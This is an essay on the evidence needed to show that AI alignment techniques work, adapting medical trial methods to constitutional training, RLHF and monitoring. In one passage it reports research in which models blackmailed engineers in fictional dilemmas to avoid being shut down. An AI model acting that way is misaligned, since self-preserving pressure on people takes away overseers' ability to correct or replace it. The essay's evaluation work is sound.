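# What Randomised-Trial-Grade Evidence for AI Alignment Techniques Would Require

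## Randomised trials, the ranking of evidence, and the alignment claims at issue

An alignment technique is anything that developers do to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or to its surroundings, to make it behave as intended. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use several such techniques and say they make their products less harmful. Medicine has long experience with similar claims about new treatments, and its main tool for testing them is the randomised controlled trial (RCT). An RCT assigns units to an intervention or a comparator by chance, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. The comparator may be nothing, a placebo or the usual method, and each group is called an "arm" of the trial. In medicine the units are mostly patients. In a trial of an alignment technique they could be conversations,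 users, organisations or whole training runs.

Researchers already run randomised trials with AI, but mostly not to test alignment techniques. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that give some people access to an AI system, withhold it from others, and measure how the people perform. A trial of an alignment technique would instead vary the technique and measure the AI's behaviour and its effects on people.

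### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

In Camden, New Jersey, a coalition of health care providers ran a programme for patients who kept returning to hospital. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited these patients after discharge, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits. The programme won national attention and spread to other cities on weak evidence, including a before-and-after analysis of 36 patients. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) then tested it in *Health Care Hotspotting* by randomly assigning 800 patients, about half to the programme and half to usual care.

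Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme group had gone back to hospital, compared with 61.7% of the control group. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the rate was 0.82 percentage points higher in the programme group. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, ran from a reduction of 5.97 points to an increase of 7.61, which left room for a small benefit but not a large one.

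Data from the programme group alone would have made the programme look more effective. The share of its patients with a hospital admission fell by 38 points, from 100% in the six months before enrolment to 62% in the six months after. Only people with at least one admission in the previous six months could join, so the first figure had to be 100%, and any lower figure afterwards would look like an improvement whether or not the programme worked. The control group's admissions fell in much the same way. When Finkelstein and colleagues used an earlier baseline, 12 to 18 months before the programme, the share for the same patients rose by 29 points.

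People chosen because they are at an extreme tend to drift back towards their average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* identifies this as one of two weaknesses in before-and-after studies. The other is that the surroundings also change, for example through economic shifts or growing public awareness of a problem. Sellers have little reason to correct for either. *Digital health tools and point solutions* describes vendors who enrol patients just after a heart attack, compare their later costs with those from the year of the attack, and credit the software with the fall.

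AI developers make comparisons of the same kind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes how a developer usually assembles adversarial prompts (requests written to provoke bad behaviour), scores the model's responses for harmfulness, and compares the results with those of earlier versions or with a fixed threshold. But the developer may have changed the training data, the size of the model and the filters around it between versions, as well as the alignment technique.

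Regression to the mean can also make a useless fix look effective. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer to each of 1,000 prompts. One run yields about 100 failures. If the developer applies a fix that does nothing and re-runs only those 100 prompts, about ten will fail again, and the fix will appear to have removed about 90% of the failures.

### What random assignment adds

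The difference in outcomes between any two groups is the effect of the intervention plus whatever difference the groups would have shown without it. The second part comes from confounders, which are factors other than the intervention that differ between the groups and affect the outcome, such as the severity of a patient's illness or the underlying capability of a model. Researchers can adjust only for the confounders they have measured.

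Random assignment protects against both measured and unmeasured confounders because it doesn't depend on either. Any one trial will still have some imbalance, but statisticians can calculate its likely size, and the confidence interval allows for it. In the Camden trial, the two groups had averaged 1.72 and 1.78 admissions in the six months before the trial. This protection depends on nobody influencing the assignment, so the trial used a tamper-proof procedure with an external record.

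Randomisation also protects only the comparison between the groups it created. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the same data, found that patients who participated more in the programme had lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days. It concluded that the original analysis could have missed a real benefit, and perhaps it did. But the trial did not randomise how much each patient took part. People with stable housing and a telephone may find it easier both to keep appointments and to stay out of hospital, so attributing the lower readmission rates to the programme requires assumptions that the main result does not.

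### From a ladder of evidence to GRADE

Medicine ranks types of evidence by how well they guard against such errors. A typical ranking puts expert opinion at the bottom, followed by case reports, which describe one patient or a few, and then observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who did not. Randomised trials rank higher still, and systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the trials on a question by a stated method, rank highest. GPnotebook's *Hierarchy of strength of evidence used in NICE technology appraisals* follows this order for the British body that appraises new treatments. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (OCEBM) puts mechanistic reasoning at the bottom instead of expert opinion. People often use this kind of reasoning in AI when they argue that a technique must make a model safer because of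 the way it works.

OCEBM describes its ranking as a short-cut for busy readers and warns against treating it as a verdict. An observational study with a dramatic effect can be stronger evidence than a review of a few inconclusive trials. GRADE, medicine's most widely used system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence, has rules for making such judgements. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) set them out in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*. Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while observational evidence starts at low because of confounding and the way people end up in each group. Reviewers then lower the rating, usually by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one.

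Five problems can bring a rating down:

- *Risk of bias* covers faults in how researchers ran the studies, such as predictable assignment, missing participants or assessors who knew who had received what. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a trial of back surgery in which the surgeon, unblinded, rated the results. They take off two levels.
- *Inconsistency* means that studies disagree and nobody can explain why. An explained disagreement is less damaging. Surgery on the carotid artery helps patients with symptoms and severe narrowing and appears to harm those with neither, so reviewers can report the two groups separately.
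- *Indirectness* means that the studies involved different people, interventions, comparators or outcomes from the ones in question. It includes surrogate endpoints, measures that stand in for the harm that matters because they are quicker or easier to observe.
- *Imprecision* means too few participants or events, and so a confidence interval too wide to guide a decision.
- *Publication bias* arises when results decide which studies appear. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator judged 38 positive, and 37 of those reached print. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 went unpublished and 11 appeared as positive.

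Three features can raise a rating, mostly for observational evidence. One is a large effect, because ordinary confounding is unlikely to explain the whole result if a treatment at least halves or doubles a risk and the studies are otherwise sound. For example, observational studies found that cyclists wearing helmets had about a third the odds of head injury of those without, so this evidence is rated moderate. A fivefold change in risk can justify raising the rating by two levels.

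Another is a dose-response pattern, in which more of the intervention brings more of the effect. Such a pattern can be misleading. Studies once found that the risk of pancreatic cancer rose with coffee consumption, but smoking turned out to be the cause, and heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

The last is confounding that would work against the result. A review covering 38 million patients found higher death rates in for-profit hospitals, although the not-for-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients. Correcting for that would widen the gap, which makes the finding more credible. In their simplified version of GRADE, Guyatt and colleagues keep only large effects and dose-response.

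Under these rules, some treatments can be shown to work without a trial. Doctors could see that insulin works in diabetic ketoacidosis because untreated patients almost always did badly. An alignment technique with an equally stark and immediate effect would not need a trial either. But studies that follow only treated subjects are nearly always rated very low, because they lack a comparison group observed at the same time. Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer, such as a bowel perforation during colonoscopy.

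### Three techniques and what developers claim for them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of answers to train a language model. Typically, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The usual claim is that raters prefer the resulting answers and that fewer of those answers are toxic or dangerous.

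Constitutional training uses written principles, and AI feedback or documents based on these principles replace much of the work of human raters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its principles. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training and that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

Monitoring leaves the model unchanged and checks its inputs, outputs or internal activity during use to flag, block or review harmful behaviour. Developers claim that a monitor catches a given share of harmful exchanges and wrongly stops few legitimate ones. Wrongful blocks cannot occur without a monitor, so a careful count of them on live traffic needs no control group, much as with perforations in colonoscopy. Showing that the monitor reduces harm does require a comparison with use without it, because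 a count of blocked messages doesn't show how much harm was prevented.

### Test scores, behaviour in use, and harm

"This technique makes the model safer" can mean that the technique changes the model's test scores, changes its behaviour in actual use, or reduces harm to people. The table gives an example of each claim for each technique.

| Technique | Test scores | Behaviour in use | Harm to people |
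|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Fewer harmful answers to a fixed set of prompts | Fewer harmful answers in users' own conversations | Fewer people injured, defrauded or driven to self-harm |
| Constitutional training | Less blackmail in fictional dilemmas | Less deception by AI agents doing real work | Smaller losses for the people and firms that rely on those agents |
| Monitoring | More planted attacks detected | Fewer harmful exchanges completed on live traffic | Fewer successful crimes or injuries |

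Anthropic's publications contain more than one kind of claim. The constitution's statement is about behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from research in which models from across the industry faced fictional ethical dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. A lower rate of blackmail in such scenarios would be a change in test scores, and further evidence would be needed to show that agents in real offices behave better.

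Kaur lists three conditions for inferring a model's behaviour in use from its test performance. The test must be large enough to separate a real difference from noise. Its inputs must represent those the model will receive in use. Good performance must also carry over to situations outside the test, which it will not do if the model has merely learned to pass.

How far the two can diverge is clear from a calculation by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They multiply the share of harmful test requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that are of that type:

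exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, these topics made up 0.05% and 0.14% of queries. The formula gives about 11 unrefused requests per million queries for self-harm and about 69 for hate or toxicity. The test failure rate for hate or toxicity is about twice that for self-harm, but the estimated exposure is about six times as high. These estimates assume that the model refuses real requests as often as test ones.

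Exposure is an imperfect measure of harm. A person who receives dangerous instructions may ignore them or may already have them, and one rare answer may do more damage than thousands of rude ones. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled justification for the levels in just 14. They point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

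### What "trial-grade" means

Trial-grade evidence for an alignment technique must meet five requirements. First, the trial must compare outcomes with and without the technique, assigned at random. Second, its endpoint, the outcome on which the trial is judged, must be harm to people, behaviour in use, or a measure that researchers have shown to predict one of these. Third, the trial must be large enough to detect a worthwhile effect or rule one out. Fourth, it must guard against bias, for instance by preventing anyone from influencing the assignment and by not telling scorers which arm they are scoring. Fifth, researchers must publish the plan in advance and release the results whether or not they favour the technique.

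Randomisation alone does not guarantee high-certainty evidence. Under GRADE, a small, unblinded trial of a surrogate endpoint can be downgraded from high to very low certainty. Even a flawless randomised comparison of test scores supports only a claim about test scores. To claim that a technique protects people, a developer has to measure what happens to people or establish the link between the scores and the harm.

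## Writing the claim so that a trial could test it

"Constitutional training makes the model safer" is too vague for a trial to test. It doesn't specify the comparison model, the users, or what counts as safer. A more specific claim can still have gaps. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of responses that fell short of the company's standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. This claim specifies an outcome and a kind of conversation, but the treatment is "the latest update", which may combine a training technique with other changes.

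Medical researchers close such gaps by writing an estimand, an exact statement of the effect that a trial is meant to estimate. Most follow E9(R1), a guideline that the International Council for Harmonisation, which aligns the rules of drug regulators, released in 2019. The American regulator's edition is the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). As Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024) explain in *The estimands framework*, an estimand has five parts:

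- the *population* for whom researchers want to know the effect
- the *treatment* and its comparator
- the *outcome variable* recorded for each participant
- the handling of *intercurrent events*, which happen after treatment starts and change what the outcome means or whether it exists at all
- the *summary measure* that compares the arms, such as a difference or a ratio

*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guideline strictly has four parts and treats intercurrent events separately. Either way, researchers have to settle all five before the trial starts.

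### A running example

Suppose a developer claims that adding constitutional training to its usual post-training cuts the rate at which a chat model affirms users' delusional beliefs from 10 to 5 per 100,000 conversations. Post-training is everything a developer does to turn a model that only continues text into a usable assistant.

The figures are invented but plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. In some conversations, Claude validated stories of persecution or grandiose spiritual identities. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 10 per 100,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure measures how often a model affirms delusions, but both are consistent with a rate of 10 per 100,000 conversations.

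The table gives an estimand for this claim and shorter ones for an RLHF claim and a monitoring claim. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions an operator places before every conversation.

| Part | Constitutional training (running example) | RLHF | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Adult users of the developer's chat app, under its standard system prompt, for 12 weeks after assignment | Adult users of a health-advice app | Accounts on a live chat service |
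| Treatment and comparator | Usual post-training plus constitutional training, against usual post-training alone | Training on sample answers plus RLHF, against training on sample answers alone | A monitor that blocks the replies it flags, against the same monitor recording flags without blocking |
| Outcome variable | Whether, anywhere in a conversation, the model endorses or builds on a belief that clinicians judge delusional | Whether a conversation contains advice that doctors judge dangerous | Whether the account holder obtains working instructions for fraud |
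| Intercurrent events | User switches model, provider updates both arms, or system prompt changes in both arms: keep counting all conversations in the app, in the original arm | User switches model: keep counting | User rephrases a blocked request: count the new attempt |
| Summary measure | Ratio of the rates per 100,000 conversations (claimed value 0.5), with the difference alongside | Difference in rates per 1,000 conversations | Difference in the share of accounts |

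The trial in the running example counts conversations but assigns each user to one model. If researchers assigned each conversation separately, the effect of one model could carry over into a user's conversation with the other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) suggests that such carryover is possible. Its analysis of over 390,000 messages from 19 people's delusional exchanges with chatbots found signs of a feedback loop, in which the people had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot and the chatbot had a longer-lasting influence on them. One heavy user could also account for several of the ten affirmed conversations, so the trial should also report the share of users with at least one such conversation.

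### What happens after the trial begins

In a drug trial, patients stop taking the drug, take something else as well, or die. The FDA guidance does not treat such events as defects, because they happen in ordinary practice too. In a trial of a chat model, a user may pick an older model from the app's menu. E9(R1) offers five ways to handle this:

- *Treatment policy*: keep counting the user's conversations, whichever model produced them.
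- *Hypothetical*: estimate what would have happened if nobody could switch.
- *Composite*: count the switch itself as a bad outcome, alongside affirmed delusions.
- *While on treatment*: count conversations only up to the switch.
- *Principal stratum*: estimate the effect among users who would have stayed with either model.

These answer different questions, and some are hard to use. Hernán and colleagues object that nobody can identify the members of a principal stratum, since each user experiences only one arm. They also argue that "while on treatment" is a rule for handling data and doesn't define the effect.

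Providers can also cause intercurrent events by updating their models. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run studies of how access to AI changes people's performance. One described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches both arms at once, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the technique's effect in a changing system. If the update reaches one arm first, the arms differ in more than the technique. Freezing the model versions avoids both problems.

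Even an update applied to both arms can change the result. If it halves the affirmation rate in each, from 10 and 5 per 100,000 to 5 and 2.5, the ratio is still one half, but the difference shrinks from 5 to 2.5 per 100,000. Both the ratio and the difference are therefore required in the table.

The same reasoning applies to the system prompt. If the developer changes the prompt in both arms, the change becomes part of the trial's conditions. If the developer rewrites it only for the constitutionally trained model, the new prompt becomes part of the treatment, and the trial can no longer isolate the effect of the training.

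Automatic switching between models needs particular care. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* reports that OpenAI routes sensitive exchanges to safer models. In the running example, such a router could send many of the most important conversations to a model outside both arms. Counting those conversations would measure the effect of constitutional training when added to the router. Excluding them would discard the riskiest conversations, perhaps more from one arm than the other.

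### Intention-to-treat analysis

In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers compare people by the arm they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. Suppose users in the constitutional arm switch to the older model for 20% of conversations, and these have the old rate of 10 per 100,000. The arm's rate is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 per 100,000, so the measured reduction is 40% instead of 50%. Hernán and colleagues argue that such a result, though often called biased, correctly measures the effect of assignment, which here means giving people the new model in an app that lets them switch.

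Dropping the switchers to recover the 50% can create a false effect. Suppose constitutional training leaves the affirmation rate unchanged but gives the model a tone that irritates people with delusions. In each arm, 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations come from such people, and the model affirms a delusion in 10 of them. Half of these people in the constitutional arm then switch to the older model. If analysts drop their conversations, about 5 affirmations remain among 99,500 conversations, and the technique appears to have halved the rate. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps the switchers and gives 10 affirmations per 100,000 conversations in both arms.

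The per-protocol effect is the effect if everyone had kept to their assigned treatment. It differs from the effect among people who did keep to their treatment, and estimating the per-protocol effect requires measuring and adjusting for the reasons people switch. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends intention-to-treat as the main analysis, with an estimate for people who complied as a check.

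An intention-to-treat analysis can measure harm only within the developer's own app, because the developer cannot see what happens after a user leaves for a rival company's chatbot. It also tends to make the arms look alike, which the FDA guidance warns is a weakness when the claim is that two treatments are equivalent. A developer who wants to show that constitutional training does not make a model less helpful should therefore plan a per-protocol estimate too.

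An intention-to-treat analysis sometimes estimates an effect that isn't useful to know. Kahan and colleagues describe a trial of two ways of giving fluids during emergency bowel surgery, in which some patients' operations were cancelled after randomisation. The fluids could not affect those patients, and including them pulled the estimated effect towards zero. Similarly, most chatbot conversations never touch on a delusion, so researchers might want to analyse only those that do. But a model's earlier replies can influence whether a user voices a delusion later, so the selected conversations could come from different kinds of people in each arm. Researchers can avoid this by selecting users based on what they wrote before assignment.

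### Compared with what?

The running example adds constitutional training to the usual post-training, much as a drug trial may add a new medicine to standard care. Other comparators would change the question, and the table gives invented rates for three of them. The constitutionally trained model's rate is 5 per 100,000 in each case.

| Comparator | Question | Comparator's rate per 100,000 | Reduction |
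|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model: usual post-training only | Does adding constitutional training help? | 10 | 50% |
| Placebo training: the same amount of extra training on unrelated material | Do the principles matter, or would any extra training do? | 8 | 37.5% |
| Current best method for reducing affirmed delusions | Should developers use constitutional training instead? | 6 | About 17% |

A developer could truthfully advertise any of these reductions. Comparing the technique with the untreated model helps a developer decide whether to add it, if nothing better is available. Comparing it with placebo training helps researchers explain why it works. Only the last comparison helps a developer who already has an effective method decide whether to replace it.

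"Untreated" also needs a definition. Sharma and colleagues note that post-training now often includes synthetic data generated from constitutions or similar specifications. If the developer's usual post-training includes such data, the comparator has received part of the treatment, and the trial will underestimate the effect of constitutional training as a whole. The plan should list what both arms receive.

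### One model, a technique or a deployed system

A developer could assign a million users to two models and still have only one training run per arm. Repeating the same procedure with a different random seed might produce a model with a different affirmation rate, so the trial would support a claim only about the two models tested. A claim about constitutional training as a technique requires several training runs per arm, and preferably more than one kind of model.

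A claim about a deployed system covers the model together with its system prompt, memory, filters and other surrounding components. The system may become safer because the developer improved a filter, even if the model hasn't changed.

*Principles and Guidelines* includes a template for keeping conclusions within these limits. Adapted to the running example, the template would read: "Among adult users of this app, assignment to model A instead of model B changed the rate of affirmed delusions by [amount] (confidence interval [range]) over 12 weeks. Extending this finding to other models or apps requires more evidence."

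### Can tests of a model reveal how a system behaves?

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that tests of a model cannot support claims about a deployed system. They write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. S is the scaffold around it, including the system prompt, memory, tools and interface. C is the context, meaning the users, their tasks and any human oversight.

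Their example is a model that advises on drug interactions. One clinic's system passes each question straight to the model, while another makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it answers. The two systems behave differently even though the weights are identical, so nobody could work out the behaviour (B) from the model (M) alone.

Vishwarupe and colleagues support the argument with an audit of 16 benchmarks. Two trained coders scored each benchmark on eight aspects of interaction, such as whether it tests how a model handles an unclear request. None measured whether a model helps users check its answers, and only one even partly covered whether users can steer how the model works. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of aspects influenced this result. A benchmark could also score zero on both of these aspects and still measure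 affirmed delusions well. The more relevant finding for trials is that realistic source material does not guarantee a realistic test. WildBench, for example, draws on more than a million logs of real conversations but scores only single responses.

They also ran an experiment with three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered 15 user prompts under four system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. One system prompt was plain, and the others told the model to clarify the request, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user verify the answer. Coders who did not know which system prompt was used scored the transcripts from 0 to 2. On the 12 user prompts that left out needed details, the verification system prompt raised Claude's average score for verification support from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four system prompts, and Llama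 averaged 1.25 with the plain one and 0.50 with the verification one.

This is good evidence that the effect of a scaffold can depend on the model. But with 12 prompts per combination, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on GPT-4o. It varied only the system prompt, included no real users, and measured whether answers included aids to checking, not whether anyone came to harm. Claude also did far better with the verification prompt than its score with the plain prompt would have suggested, which undercuts the paper's own rule that evidence from a lower level sets an upper bound on claims about a higher one.

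The formula shows that M does not determine B. A trial of a training technique has a narrower aim, which is to estimate how B changes when M changes:

effect = f(M₁, S, C) − f(M₀, S, C)

M₁ is the model with the technique and M₀ is the model without it. Random assignment gives both arms the same mix of scaffolds (S) and contexts (C), apart from chance, so researchers can estimate the average effect for that mix without knowing how S and C work or holding either fixed.

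Fixing S and C is reasonable when the claim concerns a single app with a stable system prompt, and the trial tests that app with its ordinary users. It is also reasonable when earlier tests across varied prompts and contexts have found similar effects. It is risky when outside companies build products on the model and write their own system prompts. Conversation length also matters. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, so a test made up of short exchanges could overstate how well a technique works for the people most at risk.

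Suppose constitutional training cuts the affirmation rate from 10 to 5 per 100,000 in the developer's own app but leaves it at 40 in companion apps. If companion apps carry a fifth of all conversations, the overall rate falls from 16 to 12, a reduction of 25%. The developer's claim of a 50% reduction would be true only of its own app.

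## Comparing training methods in the laboratory

Before a developer releases a new model, its researchers usually run an ablation. They train one model with a component of the training method and another with that component removed or replaced, then give both the same tests. In the running example, they would start from a base model, which has had its main training on text (pretraining) but no post-training. One copy would get the usual post-training, and another would get constitutional training as well. They would then compare how often each copy affirms delusions in test conversations.

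Researchers comparing training methods have more control than doctors running a clinical trial, because they can start both arms from identical copies of a model. The comparison can still mislead if the arms differ in more than the technique or if researchers train too few models.

### What else can differ between the arms

The table lists the main confounders in an ablation. Scoring can also favour one arm, which a later section covers. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training.

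| Difference | How it misleads | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of data | More text may improve a model whatever the text contains | Same number of tokens in each arm |
| Content of data | New documents change style, format and topic along with the principles they teach | Placebo training on matched documents |
| Compute | Extra training steps can change behaviour by themselves | Same number of steps and same stopping rule |
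| Tuning effort | Researchers try many settings for their own method and leave the comparator on its defaults | Equal search for good settings in every arm |
| Base model | A safer starting model makes the technique look effective | Same base model in both arms, then a repeat with other base models |
| Checkpoint selection | The best-scoring checkpoint is partly a lucky one | A selection rule fixed in advance, applied to questions outside the final test |
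| Random seed | Chance differences between training runs look like an effect | Several runs per arm |
| Leaked test items | A model that saw the test in training can recall the answers | Questions written after training or withheld from it |

Checkpoint selection can make a technique appear to have a sizeable effect when it has none. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, but their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will score about 3 points above their average. If researchers pick the best checkpoint for the new technique and the last one for the comparator, the technique will appear to raise scores by about 3 points.

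Researchers may deliberately leak test material into the training data as part of a method. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs that behave well. They generated these documents from 2,671 of their own test questions, about 2,800 for each question. On those questions, this model made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents.

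The improvement might have been limited to questions covered by the training documents, so Tice and colleagues also used 1,503 questions for which they had generated no documents. On these, the share of misaligned choices was 6%, compared with 40% for the comparison model, so the benefit extended beyond the covered questions. Another model read about AIs that behave badly. Its share of misaligned choices rose to 51% on the covered questions but stayed at 40% on the withheld ones. Without the withheld questions, this increase would have looked like a general effect.

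### Placebo training

A placebo pill looks and tastes like the medicine but lacks the active ingredient. In placebo training, the comparator model is trained on the same number of tokens, for the same number of steps and in the same format, as the treated model, but without the content or feedback that is supposed to produce the effect.

What a placebo should leave out depends on the claim being tested. A placebo for constitutional training could use similar documents without the principles. A placebo for RLHF could use the same answers with the raters' preferences shuffled, so that the model still gets feedback but it carries no information about which answers people prefer.

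*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses shuffling of this kind. Its control arms change only which labels are paired with which prompts, and keep the same prompts, vocabulary, number and order of examples, optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and number of updates. A stricter version also preserves how often each word appears as the answer, in case word frequency explains the gain.

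A shuffled control can show that a method adds nothing. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares seven training arms, each run with three seeds. One method, which rewards individual steps of a task, finished 2.3 points below its own shuffled control. Three seeds were too few to establish that the two were equivalent to within 3 points, but there was no sign that the method's information about individual steps was helping.

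### Random rewards that raised maths scores

The best-known case of an effective placebo comes from training models on maths. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a relative of RLHF, a program checks each answer and gives the model a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this check with progressively worse signals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths, and tested it on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

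| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards, which served as the placebo, produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The model trained with correct rewards scored 29.1 points higher than the untrained model, but only 7.7 points higher than the model trained with random rewards.

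The same random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. A researcher who tested a useless reward only on Qwen, and compared the result with the untrained model, could therefore have reported a gain of 20 points. Shao and colleagues also re-tested two published training methods and found strong gains on Qwen models but often none elsewhere. They recommend testing such methods on several model families.

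"Spurious Rewards" traces part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing computer code in its answers, although it had no means of running the code. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to over 90%.

The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for a group of answers, so random rewards should cancel out. But they can still strengthen a model's habits because the algorithm also clips each update, typically at a 20% change in the probability of any token. Under random rewards, clipping tends to push a probability back down if it has risen past the upper limit and back up if it has fallen past the lower one. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can never pass because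 a probability cannot exceed 1. Only the upward push affects such tokens, so the model's strongest habits grow stronger. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that the model had already seen the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in 2025, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero.

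Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on them. Random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers made it collapse. They concluded that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve answers it had already memorised.

The evidence of contamination is strong, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because the new problems were also of a different kind and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers instead of all-or-nothing rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the question as open. It describes a third explanation, that strong models can benefit from random rewards even without contamination, and notes gains in some models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026)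 also suggests that the starting model matters, since one of two models changed more than the other when both trained on identical answers with identical random rewards.

The untrained model's score was also a poor baseline. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the format of the prompt can shift it substantially. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the markers that lay out a conversation, lowered the scores of its base models, and that much of the apparent gain from training only made up for this loss. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model whose training is said to improve reasoning should at least beat an untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

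Researchers can guard against these errors without settling the cause. They can add a random-reward arm, use several model families, prompt the comparator well, and test on questions newer than the models. Shao and colleagues used such questions from the 2025 edition of AIME, an American maths competition. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

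### A placebo for constitutional training

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, applied the placebo idea to alignment. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution. Most were stories about an AI character, and the rest were conversations in which an assistant advises someone facing a dilemma. For the placebo, they used almost the same procedure to produce about 18,000 documents from an invented handbook on careful work, which covered topics such as thoroughness and correcting mistakes but not ethics, honesty or harm. The two collections contained 45.1 million and 45.8 million tokens.

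The documents also had to match in style. A third of the system prompts in the constitutional collection began with the label "Deployment context:", and the opening "This assistant" was more common in the placebo collection (60%) than in the constitutional one (11%). Models can learn such differences, so Lowet and Kurzeja removed most of the repeated labels and balanced the openings across the two collections.

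They then trained small add-ons that change the behaviour of Qwen3.5-4B. Each add-on has about 200,000 parameters, compared with about 4 billion in the model itself. They used three seeds per arm, and for each seed the constitutional and placebo add-ons started from the same values. The tests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

The constitutional add-ons made the model resist jailbreaks more often. Its resistance rate against attacks spread over several messages was about 15 percentage points higher than the unmodified model's. The placebo add-ons made the model less resistant to single-message attacks and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

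The extra training was therefore not neutral. If the placebo had lowered resistance by 5 points on a test where the constitutional add-on raised it by 15, the principles would account for a 20-point difference, and ignoring the placebo would understate their effect. In the previous section's invented figures, the placebo helped, so ignoring it overstated their effect. Researchers cannot know the direction of this error without running the placebo arm.

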